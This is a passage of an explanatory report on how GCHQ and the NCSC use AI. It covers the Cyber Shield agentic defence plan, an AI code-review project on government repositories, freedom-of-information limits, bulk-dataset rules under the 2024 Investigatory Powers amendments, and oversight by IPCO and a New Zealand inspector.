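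The published accounts also don't make clear who would decide if the national system and a company disagreed. Computer Weekly describes agents that run national operations on behalf of the UK, or else work under the authority of individual organisations. The national system might try to disconnect a server, for example, and the company that owns it might refuse because thousands of customers depend on it. The NCSC's emphasis on owners' control suggests that the decision would be the company's.

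### What is running now

Cyber Shield was still being built in autumn 2026. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its Annual Review for the year to the end of August, describes it as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response".

The NCSC has, however, helped to run a smaller project with some of the same aims. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the project but does not call it part of Cyber Shield. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier AI to look for flaws in public government code. The code was already public, so the teams could give it to AI companies' models with little extra review.

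One team used AI to review each code repository in six stages. The first stage sorted the possible flaws, later stages checked and challenged them, and the last wrote a summary. In one case, the AI downgraded a finding after detecting a backup mechanism. A member of the team then checked every line and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and used AI to follow up the results, looking especially for ways an attacker could combine several weaknesses.

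The participants produced 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each before staff costs. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The total includes weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained, so £32 is not the cost of finding a new flaw. The government did not say how many of the findings were new or how many false alarms people had to discard.

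One of the critical flaws was in a repository for an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and an automated process would copy the text into its own settings and run it as code. The attacker might then have stolen access credentials or tampered with the repository. The project shows that frontier AI can find serious flaws in real government code. People did the checking and decided what to escalate, so the project is much weaker evidence that agents can safely defend a network by themselves. The government plans a second phase with more departments and with code that is not public.

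### Doubts about Cyber Shield

Most practitioners who commented on the July plan welcomed it but doubted it would work as quickly as the NCSC hopes. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told SecurityWeek that many essential organisations still depend on old equipment and slow repair schedules. An agent can find a flaw in seconds, but that helps less if the machine is 20 years old and its operators are afraid to restart it.

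Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber training company, asked in Computer Weekly whether anyone would act on a large scanner's results or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". The government's project partly supports his concern. Its teams learned that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and the government warns that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Good filtering kept the work manageable across nine organisations, but a national system would produce many more findings.

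Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, a penetration testing company, objected on different grounds. He argued that most organisations fall to weak passwords, poor monitoring and configuration mistakes, many of which an AI agent wouldn't flag. He is probably right about the causes, but less convincing about what an agent would miss. AI helped to find the flaw that let outsiders run code through a comment, which was largely a configuration mistake in an automated process. A red agent could also try common passwords. Another reply, from SecurityWeek, is that organisations already know how to fix today's basic failures, whereas Cyber Shield is meant for future attacks. The NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen attacks run autonomously from beginning to end against real systems.

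All these critics work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in where the government spends its money. But the NCSC shares some of their concerns. Haigh wrote of "significant delivery challenges" and said the government could not build the system alone.

The NCSC has also explained why defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers do. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker mostly has to work out whether an exploit exists and how to avoid detection, while a defender usually needs permission from whoever runs the system and has to answer for what happens next. An attacker may be satisfied with an agent that crashes nine servers and breaks into a tenth, but a defender whose agent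 crashed nine servers to save one would have caused most of the damage.

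## What GCHQ has not disclosed

To judge GCHQ's AI, an outsider would need to know which systems it runs, whose data they process, how often they are wrong, how often analysts overrule them, and what their alerts led to. GCHQ has disclosed almost none of this for the four areas it named in 2021, though cyber defence is a partial exception.

| Area | Most specific public information | What is missing |
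|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Fleming's 2021 remark that AI helped in "protecting children" | Whether GCHQ runs a grooming detector, whose messages it scans, its false-alarm rate, how many alerts analysts reject, and any rescues or arrests that followed |
| Disinformation | The possible uses in the 2021 paper | Whether any tool is running, whose accounts it examines, how often it mistakes real people for bots, how often analysts correct it, and whether anyone acted on the results |
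| Trafficking | The possible uses in the 2021 paper | Whether GCHQ maps networks or predicts cargoes with AI, whose financial records it uses, how many links are wrong, how many analysts reject, and any seizures |
| Cyber attacks | The Cyber Shield plan, and 407 findings from a project on public government code | Which AI tools defend live networks, whose traffic they monitor, how often they block something harmless, how often people reverse them, and which attacks they stopped |

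Error rates and overruling rates are most useful together. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, 100 of them wrong, and analysts reject only 10. The analysts have missed at least 90 mistakes. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell whether "augmented intelligence" works as GCHQ describes it or whether analysts mostly approve what the software suggests.

GCHQ may well have this information. In the 2021 paper, it promised to test whether its methods were valid and reliable, to check its models' outputs for discrimination, and to record a lifecycle plan for each AI system. It has good reason to keep some of the results secret, since a groomer who knew which phrases a detector misses would use them. Publishing a yearly false-alarm rate seems less likely to help anyone evade the detector.

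### Freedom of information and the transparency standard

GCHQ has no duty to answer freedom of information requests, so it doesn't need an exemption to refuse one. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives people a right to information from public authorities, including government departments, but section 84 excludes GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 from the definition of a government department. This exclusion also covers the NCSC.

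Asking another public body for information about GCHQ rarely helps. Section 23 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *Lownie v Information Commissioner and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024), exempts information that came from GCHQ, directly or indirectly, or that relates to it. According to *Section 23*, guidance from the data regulator, the ICO, the body holding the information doesn't have to show that releasing it would cause harm. The exemption is absolute, so nobody weighs the public interest in disclosure.

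If a journalist asked the Home Office whether GCHQ had given the police a tool for detecting grooming, the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it holds any information on the subject. The National Crime Agency, like GCHQ, is outside the Freedom of Information Act. Section 23 of the Act also lists the Intelligence and Security Committee and the Judicial Commissioners, so a request for their papers would probably fail as well.

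A separate government transparency standard requires central government bodies to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. It does not bind GCHQ, because the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) excludes any organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act.

Some of the tools in the 2021 paper would probably fall under the standard if an ordinary department ran them. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, even if the software only sorts or scores cases and a person makes the final decision.

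The standard also lets a department protect secrets by describing its data in general terms or marking a single entry as exempt on national security grounds. Under the policy, cases where a department can publish nothing are expected to be unusual. The government recommends the standard to public bodies that don't have to follow it, so GCHQ could choose to publish a limited record of a translation model, for example, explaining how it tests the model and who checks the output without revealing whose messages it translates.

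### The dispute over training data

The public has learned more about GCHQ's AI from an argument over training data than from most speeches by the agency's directors. The argument concerned bulk personal datasets, which mostly describe people of no intelligence interest. Under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needed a warrant from a Secretary of State, approved by a Judicial Commissioner, to keep or examine such a dataset, even if anyone could download it.

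The agencies and the Home Office wanted looser rules, and the government asked David Anderson to review the proposals. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) reported that GCHQ's AI researchers had used bulk personal datasets to build a "semantic language search model", then applied it to other data that GCHQ held under warrant. The model searches for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time, so an analyst who reads no Russian could search for "shipment" and find Russian documents worth translating.

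This is a current use, and much more specific than anything in the speeches. Anderson did not name the datasets or give an error rate. But the government checked his report for security before publication and asked only for relatively minor changes, so it evidently thought that revealing a particular tool's existence and purpose would not harm national security.

Anderson also wrote that the intelligence agencies had used machine learning for many years to translate languages, process audio and pick out information from huge datasets. Translation was therefore already an established use when Keast-Butler mentioned it in her 2026 lecture, though frontier AI may have made it much better.

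Anderson (2023), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, told the House of Lords that the agencies used AI and that existing capabilities such as cyber defence and the child abuse image database relied on it. The database helps to identify victims and perpetrators. His remark is evidence that the authorities use AI against child abuse, but he did not explain GCHQ's part in the database, so the remark does not show that GCHQ runs any of the tools it proposed in 2021.

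The agencies' main complaint was delay. At MI5, where the process was particularly cumbersome, the median time to add a new warrant was more than three months. AI developers need to swap training datasets as they experiment, and some standard datasets contain text from billions of web pages. An agency had to check such a dataset for sensitive personal data before using it, while its commercial partners could use the same dataset freely. Anderson heard that data scientists were baffled that they had to spend months getting warrants for ordinary open-source training data.

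The agencies proposed a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers and podcasts. The agencies' own managers would approve each dataset. Anderson found the operational case compelling but wanted a Judicial Commissioner to approve the classification, because an agency will always have an interest in putting a dataset under the lighter regime.

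The campaign group Privacy International (2023) objected that lawmakers had foreseen the technological changes when they wrote the 2016 rules. Anderson's earlier report, written to inform that legislation, had discussed big data and machine learning at length. Anderson agreed that most of the trends had been predictable, but said they had continued rapidly. Privacy International was right about the history, but lawmakers can foresee a technology and still write rules that work badly for it.

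Unlike a company that downloads the same data, GCHQ can also combine it with intercepted communications. Anderson recognised this difference as a reason for special rules for the agencies. Like the RUSI researchers, he thought the law might eventually need to focus more on how agencies use data after collecting it.

### What the 2024 Act changed

Parliament passed the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* in April of that year, and the new regime, called Part 7A, began on 14 October. It applies if the people in a dataset "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". An agency must consider all the circumstances, including:

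- the nature of the data
- how far the people made it public themselves or consented to its publication
- how far an editor or professional standards governed its publication
- how widely known it is
- how much others have already used it in public.

Anderson worried about sensitive records that hackers steal and post on an obscure part of the dark web. They are technically public, but the people in them never agreed to publication, nobody edited them and few people know they are there. Such records should fall outside Part 7A when all the factors are weighed.

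An agency head, or an official acting for them, can now authorise a qualifying dataset without a minister's warrant. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve the decision, but reviews only whether the dataset meets the privacy test. Once a commissioner has approved a category of datasets, the agency can authorise others in that category without further approval. In urgent cases the agency can act before approval, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide.

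Part 7A gives ministers a smaller role than Anderson recommended. He wanted the Secretary of State to authorise the categories, partly for political accountability, but Parliament gave that power to the agency heads. Ministers instead receive annual reports on the datasets, and the Intelligence and Security Committee receives reports on the categories. Part 7A does not require anyone to publish these reports.

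An agency can define a category partly by how it will use the data, so it could presumably create one for training language models. Every dataset in it would still have to meet the privacy test, which leaves a lot to judgement. *Comments to UK Home Office Codes of Practice* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, asked for clear criteria and stronger examples. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticised the draft codes for leaving too much room for ambiguity and arbitrary decisions.

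The episode confirms that GCHQ has built AI from personal data, and that the agencies wanted more freedom to do so. It does not show how many models GCHQ has built or which of the four areas they serve. GCHQ estimated in 2023 that only about 8% of its bulk personal datasets would qualify for the lighter regime, compared with about 20% at MI5 and MI6. But easier access may since have encouraged GCHQ to acquire more public data.

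### Ethics and human rights

GCHQ's 2021 paper was an attempt at openness, which critics writing on about:intel that year welcomed. But they thought GCHQ had offered vague ethics when it should have started from human rights law. For example, GCHQ described fairness as "that sense of equity and reasonableness we all know when we experience it". The critics objected that people can disagree endlessly about such a standard, and that it gives nobody a remedy.

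If a speech recognition model made more mistakes with one ethnic group's accent, analysts could wrongly suspect more people from that group. A human rights assessment would cover which rights the model affects, whether the interference is lawful, and how somebody could challenge it. The critics wanted GCHQ to address these questions from the design stage onwards and to consider rights beyond privacy, without abandoning ethics.

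Critics also suspected that GCHQ was applying the necessity test too narrowly. An AI tool might be the only way to get some information and still be unacceptable in a democracy. This criticism is only partly fair, because GCHQ also applies a separate proportionality test. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. GCHQ promised an AI Ethical Code of Practice with standards for its developers, but described it as an internal policy, so outsiders could not use the 2021 paper to check whether a system met those standards.

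### Privacy International's 2026 study

On 3 November 2026, Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how British intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates it. The study concludes that the agencies are "likely" using AI for tasks including summarisation, translation, finding key information, sentiment analysis and profiling. A companion article of the same title also lists mapping relationships, predicting people's movements and identifying targets.

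The researchers worked from leaked documents, procurement requests, policy papers and public statements. They acknowledged that they "had to rely on limited public information", and on assumptions based on how other countries use AI and what the tools can do. This is a reasonable way to study a secret organisation, but it can show only what GCHQ could plausibly be doing.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others. Anderson had already confirmed the use of AI to translate and to search for important information. It is plausible that GCHQ also uses AI for profiling and sentiment analysis, but a foreign agency's use of them does not show that GCHQ does the same. Privacy International also cited a reported 2021 contract for Amazon to host data for British intelligence agencies. Cloud storage makes large-scale AI easier, but the contract does not show which AI, if any,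 the agencies run on it.

The researchers found that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps on AI. They wanted stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

Privacy International also suspected that the agencies were using AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That goes further than its evidence. GCHQ still needs warrants for its most intrusive methods and must justify using the data, but outsiders have little information about how well those controls work on AI.

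### What the overseers have published

GCHQ responds to such criticism by saying that IPCO can audit its assessments of necessity and proportionality. In 2021 it also promised to explain publicly how and why it uses AI "while protecting our genuine secrets". The audits are valuable, but an assessment may justify using a model without showing that the model is accurate.

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel has since produced an AI Assessment Framework, which helps decision-makers judge whether a particular model is a suitable and justified way to achieve an operational aim (IPCO, 2025). The framework supports the legal test of proportionality but does not replace it. Because it is a general method, its publication does not show whether any GCHQ system would pass.

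The panel has only six members, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. Anderson expected AI to pose "huge challenges" for the existing overseers, and suggested that the ICO might need a larger role because of its expertise in data and AI.

The overseers publish their annual reports long after the events they cover. The government laid IPCO's report for 2024 before Parliament on 16 December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). The minister described it as positive about the use of investigatory powers, but IPCO oversees more than 600 public authorities, so that description is not specific to GCHQ or AI. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* has chapters on technology and on the panel's work.

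The Intelligence and Security Committee published its own report in December 2025, covering April 2023 to March 2025. It had issued none in 2024 because the previous committee was dissolved, according to its *Press Notice* (2025). Both reports cover periods that ended before GCHQ announced in 2026 that it was embedding frontier AI deeper into its operations, so neither could assess that work.

Anderson, who saw classified material, was impressed by the agencies' internal work on AI ethics and hoped they could publish more of it "in some form at least" to reassure the public.

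### The New Zealand review

New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, has shown one way to report publicly on intelligence agencies' use of AI without revealing technical capabilities or operations. He reviewed AI at the country's security service, the NZSIS, and at the GCSB, its counterpart to GCHQ. He wrote a classified report on their systems and controls, then published a three-page summary.

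Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. Both used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large and complex datasets for analysts to examine. This is close to GCHQ's "augmented intelligence", but Horsley was an independent inspector reporting what the agencies did, whereas GCHQ was describing its own intentions.

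Horsley also published criticisms of the agencies' AI documentation. Guidance was spread across their document systems, which could make vital information hard to find as the number of tools grew, and some documents needed to explain the risks better. The agencies had set up an expert group to develop a risk framework and a central list of AI systems, and they told him they were filling some of the gaps.

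New Zealand's agencies were still in the early stages of adopting AI, so Horsley's reassuring findings may not apply to GCHQ. But IPCO could publish the same kind of summary about GCHQ without naming any tools or targets. It could tell the public whether GCHQ lets AI make decisions about individuals, whether analysts check the results, and whether the paperwork is in order. Horsley's summary doesn't include error rates or how often analysts overruled the software.
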